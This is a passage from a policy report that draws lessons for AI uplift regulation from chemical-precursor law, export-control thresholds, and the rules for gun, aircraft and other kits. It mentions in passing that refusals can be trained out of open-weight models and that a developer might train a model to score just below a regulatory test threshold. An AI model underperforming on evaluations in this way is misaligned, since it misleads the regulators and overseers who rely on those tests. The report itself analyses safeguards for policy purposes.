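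The duties that the European Union (2019) places on sellers also depend on the buyer. A business that wants a restricted chemical must show identification, describe its trade and explain the intended use. The seller must judge whether that use fits the trade and keep the information for 18 months. Sellers must also report suspicious transactions within 24 hours, a duty that covers a longer list of chemicals at any concentration. Warning signs include a customer who can't explain what the chemical is for, wants an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash.

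The regulation's treatment of mixtures comes closest to accounting for the work a buyer would still have to do. It excludes products that contain so little of a chemical, in such a complex mixture, that extracting it would be extremely difficult, even though the chemical is the same as in a regulated product.

The regulation also has a middle category for online marketplaces, which it calls "mere intermediaries". They do not have to check each buyer's identity, but they must help sellers comply and must report suspicious transactions. They are not liable for one they miss if they had reasonable procedures for detecting it, and they do not have to monitor everything on their sites. A marketplace therefore keeps its protection by taking precautions, whereas the neutral-tool defence in most of the court cases depended on what the company intended.

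### The 1995 crackdown on methamphetamine suppliers

The best evidence that these controls can work comes from methamphetamine in the United States. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) compared drug markets and public health before and after a crackdown on precursor suppliers in mid-1995.

| Measure | Change after the crackdown |
|---|---|
| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
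| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell by 50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell by 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people arrested | Fell by 55% |

Felony arrests for methamphetamine also fell by half, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial drop in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly recovered within 18 months.

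Before-and-after comparisons can lead researchers to credit a policy with the effect of some other event. Reuter and Caulkins raised this problem in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?* (2003), an editorial on an earlier study of precursor laws. After a 1989 law, emergency hospital visits involving methamphetamine fell by 40% nationally, but visits for other drugs fell by 25% at about the same time, probably for reasons unrelated to the law. In 1995, methamphetamine visits fell by 31% while those for other drugs rose by 6%, which makes that year's crackdown a much more plausible cause. The case for a large effect in 1995 is weaker on price, which did not rise that year in the data Reuter and Caulkins used.

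They also argued that researchers should measure the total benefit over time, not just the size of the initial drop. If a crackdown halves hospital admissions and the effect then fades steadily to nothing over 18 months, it prevents as many admissions as would normally occur in four and a half months. If the rules stay in force, sellers and lawful customers still have to comply with them long after that benefit has ended.

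### Wholesalers and shops

Giommoni reviewed twelve studies by James Cunningham and colleagues, covering 26 regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico. The studies used past trends to predict what would have happened without each regulation, and most also looked at drugs or places the regulation should not have affected. Methamphetamine purity and hospital admissions fell sharply after American controls on wholesalers in 1989, 1995 and 1997. Four federal limits on shops had little or no effect on methamphetamine use.

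The most striking result followed the closure of a single Mexican company in 2007, after the authorities accused it of illegally importing pseudoephedrine. Treatment admissions for methamphetamine fell by 48% in Texas and 56% in Mexico. When Mexico banned almost all use of the chemical the next year, admissions fell by only 15% in Mexico and did not change in Texas.

Giommoni doubts some of the findings. Two controls on chemicals used to make cocaine seemed to affect American street prices at once, although cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from the field to the street. The studies also give different starting dates for the same Mexican policy, and methamphetamine in the United States became purer after two Canadian regulations. He finds the results for the American laws of the 1990s the most convincing, partly because Dobkin and Nicosia's separate study supports them.

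A study with a stronger design found similar results for limits on shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines at different times, so *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) could compare states that had acted with states that had not yet. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%. But the study found no change in drug use, as measured by workplace and hospital tests, and no increase in price. Users apparently switched to methamphetamine from elsewhere, particularly Mexico.

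Having fewer home laboratories is still a benefit, because they are dangerous and leave toxic waste. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker similarly conclude that laws requiring a prescription for these medicines can reduce the number of small laboratories but probably do little to reduce use. A Czech study, *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market*, points to a possible side effect. After the country restricted precursors, organised crime became more involved in a market that small producers had dominated.

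The difference between wholesalers and shops has a plausible explanation. Making pseudoephedrine takes a large, complex industrial plant, so there are few original sources, and controlling one affects many drug makers at once. A limit on shops mainly affects people who buy a few packets at a time, and organised groups can get round it by sending many buyers.

### Substitutes and designer precursors

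Drug makers also respond by changing ingredients. Dobkin and colleagues describe how each new federal law on methamphetamine precursors pushed producers towards products it left unregulated, and eventually towards ordinary packets of cold medicine. Regulators can be slow to control the substitutes. The United States controlled an important chemical for making cocaine in 1989, but did not control its direct substitute until 2006.

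Some producers now use designer precursors, which are chemicals altered just enough to fall outside the lists. They are easy to convert back into the original or use in its place, and most have no known lawful use. INCB (2021) acknowledges that listing chemicals one at a time is often reactive and risks producing long lists of substances that lawful industry hardly needs. The problem is especially serious for synthetic drugs, whose makers can choose from a wide array of substitutes (Midgette and Reuter, 2024).

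Regulators have therefore begun to list related chemicals as groups. In 2024, governments put 16 precursors of amphetamine-type drugs and two of fentanyl under international control (INCB, 2025). According to INCB slides, the 16 belonged to two families, of nine and seven closely related chemicals. A producer therefore can't escape control by switching to another member of the same family. The European Union still assesses and adds some chemicals one at a time. Its drugs agency announced that controls on nine more would apply from 18 September 2026 (EUDA, 2026).

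The Chemical Weapons Convention has listed families of chemicals from the start. Its schedules have only a few dozen entries, but NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024) counts 2,236 scheduled chemicals that governments had declared by the end of 2023. The convention's general purpose criterion also covers chemicals outside the schedules, so the convention already prohibited the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, which used an unlisted type of nerve agent. Governments agreed the following year to add that type to Schedule 1 so that declarations and inspections would cover it too.

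The European Commission can add an explosives precursor to the reporting list, or change a concentration limit, without new legislation. It can't add a chemical to the public ban this way, so officials can impose the lighter duty quickly, while the more restrictive one needs more debate.

### What AI regulators could borrow

Precursor law supports the idea that duties should grow with the help a product gives. A model that explains general chemistry is like an unlisted chemical with many uses and substitutes, while one that reliably corrects the hardest step in making a weapon is more like a precursor from the final stage of production. The comparison also suggests starting with record-keeping, checks on certain customers and reports of suspicious orders, which most precursor rules require of sellers, and reserving bans for cases where lawful use is small or a weaker product will do.

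Regulators could apply these duties to particular abilities instead of whole models. A general-purpose model has too many lawful uses to treat like a Schedule 1 chemical, even if a few of its answers would be very dangerous. Blocking those answers is similar to the European concentration limit, because most customers get a version that still does what they need. Researchers who need the blocked answers can go through vetting, as some AI companies already require.

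The American evidence also suggests putting the main duties on the few companies that develop the most capable models, not on the many people who use them. These companies are in a similar position to the wholesalers. But the effect might not last. Open-weight models have recently taken about half a year to match the best closed models in cybersecurity, not much longer than methamphetamine prices took to recover in 1995. A delay could still be worthwhile if defenders used it to fix software or improve the screening of DNA orders.

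A legal definition of dangerous help could combine lists with a purpose rule, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Providers would know from the lists which abilities to test for, but attackers could use unlisted abilities, and new models could have them. The purpose rule, a general ban on knowingly helping someone make a weapon, would cover those too.

### Where the comparison fails

Chemicals are used up and easy to count, while a model's help can be copied. If a hundred people each buy the monthly limit of 9 g, they have 900 g in total, and a shared logbook might reveal the pattern. If one person gets a useful answer from a chatbot, all hundred can have it by the end of the day. The length of an answer is also a poor measure of its value, because one sentence about the right material could matter more than a hundred pages of background. A monthly allowance for dangerous advice would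 therefore make no sense. Limits on use work better when a model carries out the task itself, as in a cyberattack, because each additional attack needs more computing time.

It is also harder to recognise what an AI provider is selling. A laboratory can identify a chemical and measure its concentration, but the danger of a chatbot's answer depends on who is asking and what they already know. The warning signs used to spot suspicious chemical buyers also work badly for chatbot users. A chemical buyer who seems unfamiliar with the product is unusual, but people often use a chatbot because they are unfamiliar with a subject.

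Record-keeping is also more intrusive with AI than in a shop. A shop's logbook shows that someone bought cold medicine, but a chatbot's records may include the person's illnesses, work and private worries. The European Union chose not to require general monitoring of online marketplaces, and the same limit would be sensible for AI. A provider could keep detailed records only for the few kinds of request that are closely related to weapons.

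Duties modelled on precursor law are hardest to apply to open-weight models. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can copy them without limit, and the company, unlike a chemical seller, has no later transactions to record or refuse. Any such duties would therefore have to apply before publication, through testing and a decision about whether to release the weights.

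## Export controls and performance thresholds

Precursor laws name particular substances, but that approach is less useful for computers, because a machine that can help design a weapon differs from an office machine mainly in speed. Governments that control exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) therefore often require a licence when a measurable feature exceeds a set number. An uplift threshold for AI would work in much the same way, and the United States has decades of experience with how well such thresholds hold up over time.

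### How a control list works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the main American list of dual-use goods. Many of its entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among governments that replaced the Cold War system in 1996. A typical entry describes a kind of product and sets a technical limit, such as a limit on a computer's speed. Whether a product above the limit needs a licence depends on where it is going. An exporter might be free to ship a computer to Canada, need a licence to ship it to China and have almost no chance of getting one for North Korea.

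Exporters generally don't need a licence for published information, meaning technology or software that anyone can already get without restriction, such as a journal article or open-source code.

Catch-all rules require a licence even for a product that is below the limit or not on the list at all, if the exporter knows it is for a prohibited use such as a weapons programme. In American export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, and officials can infer that awareness from signs that the exporter deliberately avoided the facts. A company selling ordinary pumps doesn't have to investigate every customer, but it can't ignore evidence that one of them is building missiles.

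### Computer limits from 1992 to 2002

For computers, the number was a speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which an exporter could calculate from the machine's design. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) gives the history of the limits. The table shows the level above which exports to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence. The first two limits also applied to most other countries.

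| Year set or announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, or 30 to 60 times the speed that required a licence in 1992.

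From 1996, the US government sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Close allies needed no licence, and embargoed countries could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where military buyers faced a lower performance limit than civilian ones until 2000. This distinction was hard to enforce. Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and took two years to agree to move them. American officials were supposed to visit exported machines to check how buyers were using them, but by January 2002 they had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers too old to still need a licence.

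### Foreign availability and controllability

Officials had two main arguments for raising the limit. One was foreign availability, meaning that buyers can get a comparable product from other countries in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. This is the export version of a post-AI baseline. The other was controllability, or whether the government could in practice stop a product from spreading, even if only American companies made it.

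The evidence for foreign availability was weak at first. In 1998 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the market and reported in its testimony *Export Controls* that American manufacturers had lost no sales in third-tier countries to foreign competitors. Those countries apparently could not buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restriction.

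Controllability was a better argument for the threshold. According to GAO (1998), a 1995 Stanford study concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive, increasingly ineffective and bad for the credibility of export controls. The government chose the same figure for civilian buyers in 1996.

Later limits followed the computer industry's sales plans. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that officials set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS because manufacturers expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available in early 2001. They tripled the limit five months later.

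A limit set close to the speed of ordinary computers soon becomes obsolete. If computer speeds double every year, a limit has to start at four times the speed of ordinary machines to last two years. But a limit that high lets buyers get many machines without a licence, even though the government could still have controlled them. Raising the limit often and by small amounts avoids this problem but makes it harder for companies to plan.

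GAO's main complaint was that officials focused on which computers they could control and neglected the dangers those computers posed. A 1997 law required the president to justify each increase in the limit by reporting on the foreign availability of the newly freed computers, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. The August 2000 justification covered only 22 of 172 known military uses at speeds up to the new limit. Another study had linked 47 of the 172 to computers with speeds between the old and new limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) again called for more thorough analysis when the limit rose to 190,000.

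Officials replied, reasonably, that a military project needs much more than a computer. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that simulating a nuclear explosion relies on data from real tests, which few countries have. In the chain model, a faster computer adds little if getting the test data is the hardest step. Some military work also needs little computing speed. Engineers designed the F-22, an advanced American fighter plane, with a 958 MTOPS supercomputer, which was much slower than a 2004 desktop. Speed was therefore a poor guide to military uplift, whatever threshold the government set.

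### Clusters and a new measure

Buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. In 2000, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS, people had built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it could not prevent this.

The clusters left their users with more work to do themselves. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory said running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data by hand. A foreign weapons laboratory with enough skilled people could manage this, so the control still stopped some buyers, but not necessarily the most worrying ones.

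By then, MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single computer's speed. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and left out factors such as how fast the machine could retrieve data from memory. A group of experts found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance, measured in weighted teraflops. The president set the new limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) criticised the choice because the agencies had not recorded how they derived it from their data. They had relied partly on a public list of the world's fastest computers, whose performance figures are self-reported. Under the new limit, 28 of 29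 computers that had recently needed licences with extensive conditions could be exported to countries such as China and Russia without a licence.

The Defense Department answered that listing every military use was impractical and that computers become obsolete within three to six years. GAO pointed out that a computer the American government no longer finds useful could still help another country's military. Similarly, an outdated AI model could still help an attacker.

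The limit still became outdated under the better measure. In December 2009, Wassenaar governments agreed to raise it, and the American president notified Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

### Encryption, missiles and spyware

Export rules for encryption set their threshold by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as many guesses as a 40-bit one. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. The government later allowed 56 bits, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. By then, foreign companies were also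 selling products with stronger encryption.

In January 2000, the US government let companies export most commercial encryption of any key length after a one-time review. The control list still contains a 56-bit figure, but broad exemptions have made it much less important. Key length also had a drawback as a threshold, because banks and their customers needed the same strong encryption that worried intelligence agencies. A threshold based on an AI model's ability to find software flaws has a similar problem, since defenders and attackers both want models that are better at it.

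The Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement, has held up better. The stricter of its two categories covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and members are supposed to refuse almost all requests to export them. The 500 kg limit comes from an estimate of the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, so it is directly connected to the harm. Most components are in the other category, where governments decide case by case.

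However, the strict category also includes some major parts, such as rocket stages and certain guidance systems, which the regime recognises as providing most of what a complete missile would. A buyer who has a rocket stage has much less work left than one who has only valves.

Members must also consider whether a buyer could trade off range against payload. A rocket advertised as carrying 400 kg for 400 km may be able to carry 500 kg for 300 km if it carries less fuel. Testing an AI model with its refusals switched off follows the same reasoning.

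Drones have been hard to fit into the missile regime. Some large surveillance drones reach both of its limits, although they are slow and have many uses besides carrying warheads. In 2020, the American government announced that it would treat many of the slower ones as if they were in the less strict category.

In 2013, the Wassenaar governments tried to control tools for "intrusion software" after reports that companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The new entries defined the tools by what they did, with no performance threshold. They covered products for creating, delivering or controlling software that evades a device's protections, as well as the technology for developing it.

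Security researchers do much of the same work to find and fix flaws. When the American government proposed its version of the rule in 2015, researchers and companies objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign colleague about a vulnerability. The government reconsidered, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted information exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The United States adopted its version only in 2021. The episode suggests that regulators should ask defenders to test a definition before it takes effect, especially if it has no numerical threshold to limit its scope.

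### From chips to model weights

American controls on AI have mostly covered the chips that train and run models. The first major rule, in October 2022, restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of an existing chip with connections slow enough to fall below the second limit. A year later, the government changed the parameters to cover it. Companies can use a precise limit both to determine exactly what they may sell and to design products that avoid the restriction.

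In January 2025, the Biden administration announced what would have been the first export controls on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). Uplift was one of the official reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned that a model could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting information for chemical or biological weapons. But the threshold was based on computing power, as in the American AI safety laws. Companies would have needed authorisation to send a closed model's weights to many countries if training the model had used 10^26 operations or more.

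The rule exempted open weights, in line with the usual treatment of published information. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The second exemption was in effect an automatic test of availability, since the control would have relaxed without officials having to wait for a study or write to Congress.

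This exemption would have kept the rule from burdening companies over help that anyone could download. It would also have ended controls on a closed model once even the least cautious developer released an open model that matched it. The Centre for Future Generations cites a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If the gap is about six months, as it has recently been in cybersecurity, a closed model would lose its controls about six months after it took the lead. The rule would not have required anyone to assess first whether the model was dangerous, and GAO had made the same complaint about controls on computers.

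A control on exporting weights also misses most of a closed model's users, who get the model's help through its provider's servers without receiving the weights. The rule was better suited to preventing companies from moving a valuable model somewhere a foreign government might take it.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw it. The administration said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed diplomatic relations. In the meantime, officials relied on existing controls. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a policy statement, issued alongside the announcement, that stressed the catch-all rules for chips used to train AI models.

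The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally withdrew the control on model weights. The rule also restricts Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which had let them use advanced chips without importing them.

An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they are for a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design.

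The rule deals with two weaknesses of the old computer controls. The old limits did not count clusters, but the rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, so an operator can't stay below the limit by spreading them across several sites. It also applies if a data centre starts serving these customers after the chips arrive. The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products.

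Under a catch-all rule, an exporter who knows about a harmful use needs a licence even if the computing power is below the limit. The remote-access control requires a licence only if the computing power exceeds the limit and the exporter knows about the customer. This exempts smaller projects, but exporters may avoid learning about their customers so that they don't need a licence. The rule therefore requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

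### Scheduled reviews and a knowledge-based backstop

A numerical threshold lets companies tell in advance whether a control applies to them. The intrusion-software entries had no such threshold, which left researchers unsure whether ordinary work needed a licence. But most numerical thresholds became outdated quickly, and governments often changed them only after products had made them impractical. Governments should therefore review any AI threshold on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months while models are improving this fast.

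The review should assess separately whether people can already get the same help elsewhere and what they could do with it. If a dangerous ability has become widely available, officials may have good reason to end a control that no longer works. They should then say how much danger remains, so that others can prepare defences.

A provider that learns a customer is trying to make a weapon should have to act, even if its model scored well below the threshold. This duty would go out of date much more slowly than a numerical threshold because it doesn't depend on the state of technology. It can't replace the threshold, though, because a determined buyer can evade controls, as Russia did when it bought computers for its weapons laboratory. The duty would also do little to control models with open weights.

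### An uplift score as the number

An export limit based on uplift would measure something closer to the danger than computing power, but it would be far less precise than the measures export officials have used. GAO's experts considered MTOPS inadequate partly because it could be wrong by a factor of two. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the top of the 95% confidence interval for the main result was about eleven times the bottom.

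Suppose a law required a licence for any model that more than doubled a novice's chance of success, and officials tested each model with one trial of that size. If 6.6% of novices succeeded without a model, a model that gave no help would still appear to more than double the rate about one time in eight. A model that tripled the rate would appear to be at or below the limit about one time in five. Two competent laboratories could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model, whereas two engineers calculating a computer's MTOPS should get the same answer.

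The law would also have to specify which end of the confidence interval counts. If officials had to prove that uplift exceeded the limit, the lower end would count, and a developer would benefit from small, uninformative trials. If the developer had to prove that uplift was below the limit, the upper end would count. Active Site's result would then fail a limit of 2, because the upper end of its interval was 2.62. This rule would give developers a reason to pay for larger trials, but it could also restrict a harmless model for a year or more while researchers organise one.

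A more practical threshold would be a score on a set of automated tests, which a developer can run in days and an outside laboratory can repeat. At each scheduled review, officials could use uplift trials to help decide whether that score still marks the right level of danger. The tests would need some secret questions that change regularly, since a developer could otherwise train a model to score just below the limit, much as Nvidia designed a chip to fit the 2022 rule.

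## Hobby kits and how much work is left to the buyer

A company may avoid the rules for a finished product by selling it as a nearly complete kit and leaving the last steps to the buyer. Lawmakers then have to decide when a box of parts counts as the product. An AI model that does most of a harmful task and leaves the rest to the user raises a similar question. The most important recent American ruling on kits concerns guns.

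### A pistol in 21 minutes

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires gun makers and dealers to have a licence, keep sales records, check buyers' backgrounds and put serial numbers on their guns. It covers any weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive, is designed to, or "may readily be converted" to do so. It also covers a gun's frame or receiver, the main structural part, when a company sells it separately.

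Some companies sold kits with unfinished parts and argued that the kits were not firearms, so none of these duties applied. The kits appealed to hobbyists, but also to criminals because the finished guns had no serial numbers. Police sent about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) for tracing in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021. The ATF traced only about 1% of suspected homemade guns to a buyer.

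In 2022, ATF issued a rule that applied the Act to any kit a buyer could "readily" turn into a working gun. The Federal Register (2022) defines the word as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy" and lists eight factors:

- how long the work takes
- how difficult it is
- what knowledge and skills it requires
- what tools it requires
- whether the buyer needs more parts, and how easy they are to get
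- how much it costs
- how much the item has to change
- whether the work might damage the item or make it malfunction.

The definition gives no cut-off for any factor and does not explain how to weigh the factors against each other. Older court cases that ATF cites give a rough idea of the range. Courts found starter guns, which fire blanks at races, readily convertible when the work took 12 minutes in one case and less than an hour in another. A gun that needed 90 minutes of work met a similar test in a different law. Guns turned into ornaments did not qualify, because restoring them would have taken a great deal of time, skill, equipment and material.

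Gun companies and hobbyists challenged the rule before it took effect. The Fifth Circuit appeals court agreed that the Act never covers a kit, however complete or easy to assemble. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion focused on one product, a pistol kit called "Buy Build Shoot". In an ATF test, someone who had never seen the kit made a working gun from it in 21 minutes, using common tools and public YouTube videos. The opinion doesn't say how much this person already knew about guns, which could have affected the time.

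Gorsuch first asked whether the kit was a "weapon". He noted that people often call an unfinished manufactured object by the name of the finished one, as when someone calls a flat-pack table a table before assembling it. The Act treats a starter gun as a weapon, even though it cannot fire bullets until someone alters it. And by covering weapons that people can convert, Congress must have meant to include some that don't work yet.

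He then asked whether a buyer could readily convert the kit, and compared it to a starter gun. If Congress considered a starter gun readily convertible, and an untrained person can convert one in under an hour, then a kit that takes no more time, effort, skill or special equipment must also qualify. For similar reasons, the Court held that the Act covers some unfinished frames and receivers.

A sufficiently incomplete or difficult kit would not be a weapon, but the majority did not decide where the line falls. Gorsuch compared the problem to the puzzle of a heap of sand, which stops being a heap as grains are removed, though nobody can say exactly when. The Court didn't have to draw the line because the challengers had argued that the rule was invalid for every kit, and one kit that clearly was a weapon defeated that argument.

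### The dissents and the tools in the box

Justice Thomas argued in dissent that a weapon is something to fight with, and that nobody can fight with a box of unfinished parts. He pointed out that a 1938 law covered "any part or parts" of a gun, but Congress replaced this in 1968 with a definition that mentions only the frame or receiver. He also worried that if an object already counts as whatever someone could turn it into, the government might treat a popular semi-automatic rifle as a machine gun. The majority replied that a different law with different wording covers machine guns.

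Justice Alito agreed with the majority about the products it had discussed. He objected to upholding a rule because it was valid for a few extreme examples, a test that the two sides had barely argued about. Thomas made the same point with an imaginary regulation that defines "motorcycle" to include every motor vehicle, a definition that would be wrong even though it correctly covers motorcycles.

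Of Thomas's arguments, the most useful for AI policy concerns the tools and instructions that come with a product. ATF's rule lets officials consider these when deciding whether an unfinished part is a frame or receiver. Thomas reproduced two ATF photographs of the same kind of unfinished part, one with tools for finishing it. Under the rule, only the part with the tools was a firearm. Thomas thought this absurd, because putting a tool next to a piece of metal does not change the metal.

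He has a point about the ordinary meaning of "receiver". But if the law's purpose is to control how easily people can get a working gun, the tools matter, because they reduce the skill and time the buyer needs. The majority left open how much weight, if any, ATF may give to tools and instructions. The answer would matter especially for chatbots, which mostly supply instructions.

### The rule after the ruling

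The Supreme Court had considered only whether the Act gave ATF the authority to issue the rule, and a constitutional challenge followed. In August 2026, Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, held that key parts of the rule were unconstitutional. According to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026), he ruled that the definitions were too vague to satisfy due process because the eight factors do not tell people when a piece of metal or plastic becomes a firearm, and they give officials too much discretion.

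O'Connor also held that the rule violates the Second Amendment. Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge* reports that he found it contrary to a colonial tradition of making guns at home. The government had compared the rule to early laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but he said those laws were different because they addressed accidents and defective products.

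His order stops ATF from enforcing these provisions against Defense Distributed, a company that sells gun kits and parts, and against current or future members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. It doesn't cover anyone else, although people can presumably gain its protection by joining the group.

The Second Amendment argument has no obvious application to AI, but the vagueness argument does. Justice Kavanaugh had raised a similar concern in 2025, when he voted with the majority but warned that a seller acting in good faith might struggle to tell which kits the rule covered. He was partly reassured because the Act punishes most violations only if the seller knew the conduct was unlawful. Justice Sotomayor thought the worry was unfounded, partly because a seller can send ATF a product and ask for a ruling.

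An AI law that depended on whether a model left a user with "little" work would face the same objection. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by giving examples of what the law does and doesn't cover, specifying a test, and letting providers ask for a ruling before release. Limiting penalties to knowing violations would also be fairer to providers, but would give them less reason to investigate what their models can do.

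### Aircraft and the 51% rule

Under American aviation law, the rules for a kit aircraft depend on how much of the work the buyer does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) normally requires an aircraft maker to show that a design meets detailed safety standards and that each aircraft matches the design. Under what pilots call the 51% rule, an aircraft can avoid this process and fly with an experimental certificate if amateurs built the "major portion" of it for their own education or recreation.

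The FAA applies the rule with a checklist that divides the construction of an aircraft into many tasks, such as making part of a wing or installing the controls. An inspector can split the credit for each task among the kit's manufacturer, any paid helpers and the amateur, and the amateur must earn more than half of the total. The checklist leaves out making engines, propellers and standard instruments, because the FAA doesn't expect amateurs to do that. The FAA also evaluates some kits in advance and publishes a list of those that leave the buyer enough to do.

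The count does not measure difficulty, and a task that takes an afternoon can earn as much credit as one that takes a month. A kit maker could do the hardest jobs in the factory and leave the buyer with a larger number of easy ones. Building an aircraft at home often takes years, but Glasair, a kit manufacturer, has offered a programme in which customers do their share in about two weeks at the company's premises, with the tools set up and staff to guide them.

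Paid help weakened the rule further. Suppose a kit leaves the buyer 55 of 100 tasks, and the buyer pays a workshop to do 40 of them. The kit still meets the standard, but the amateur has done only 15 of the 100 tasks. By 2008, the FAA was concerned that some owners were paying professionals to do most of the work, and it temporarily stopped evaluating new kits. It proposed requiring amateurs to make at least 20% of the aircraft's parts themselves, as well as assembling them, but dropped this minimum after builders objected. Its 2009 guidance kept the majority rule, required builders to disclose paid help and added a column for that help to the checklist.

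For light-sport aircraft, a different category, the FAA has allowed the factory to do more than half the work on a kit, provided that the manufacturer has already certified a ready-to-fly aircraft of the same model and declares that the kit meets industry standards. The manufacturer takes on more responsibility for safety because the buyer does less of the work.

The FAA has good reason to count the amateur's share of the work, since the exemption exists to let people learn by building. A rule on dangerous AI help would exist to prevent harm, so it matters little whether the user did 10% or 60% of the work if their share was easy.

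### Wine, radios, rockets and genes

During Prohibition, American law banned the sale of alcoholic drinks but let households make fruit juice, which many people allowed to ferment. In 1930, a group of California grape growers called Fruit Industries began selling a grape concentrate named Vine-Glo. The company delivered a keg to the customer's home, and its staff returned to tend it and, about two months later, bottle the wine. In 1931, a federal court in Kansas City ruled against another company with a similar business, and Fruit Industries withdrew Vine-Glo. Ordinary grapes and grape juice remained on sale, although people could make wine from them too. Vine-Glo's visiting staff left the customer with almost nothing to do except wait, and their visits also made it hard for the company to deny knowing what the concentrate was for.

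The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set a stricter rule for amplifier kits. In the 1970s, many users of citizens band (CB) radio, a short-range service open to the public, were illegally boosting their signals with amplifiers that companies sold for amateur radio. In 1978, the FCC banned the sale of amplifiers that worked on the relevant frequencies, including kits. The ban covered a set of parts "even if additional parts are required to complete assembly", so a seller couldn't avoid it by leaving parts out. Licensed amateurs could still build amplifiers for their own use.

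The FCC relaxed the ban in 2006 but still required that these amplifiers not boost CB signals. It can also refuse to certify an amplifier if a user could get around this limit by altering accessible wiring, or if the product comes with instructions for doing so. It therefore considers how much work it would take to undo a safeguard as well as to finish the product. Open-weight models raise a similar question, because their users can remove refusals with a little extra training.

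ATF lost a dispute over the solid fuel in hobby rockets because of weak evidence. It had classed the fuel as an explosive, so people needed a federal permit to buy larger motors. Two rocketry associations argued that the fuel burns and does not explode. An appeals court decided in 2006 that ATF had not adequately explained its view, and in 2009 a federal judge threw out the classification because the agency still had not justified it. ATF then removed the fuel from its list of explosives. The case was about what a product does by itself, not how much work is left to the buyer, but it suggests that a regulator who classes an AI model as dangerous should expect to need test results.

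A 2019 California law requires sellers of home gene-editing kits only to state on their websites and on the package that the kit is not for self-administration, meaning that people should not use it on themselves. The law applies to both simple classroom kits and advanced ones, however much work they leave to the buyer. That is reasonable because a warning label costs sellers little. A label may stop a careless customer but would not stop someone who wanted to cause harm.

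### Counting what is left

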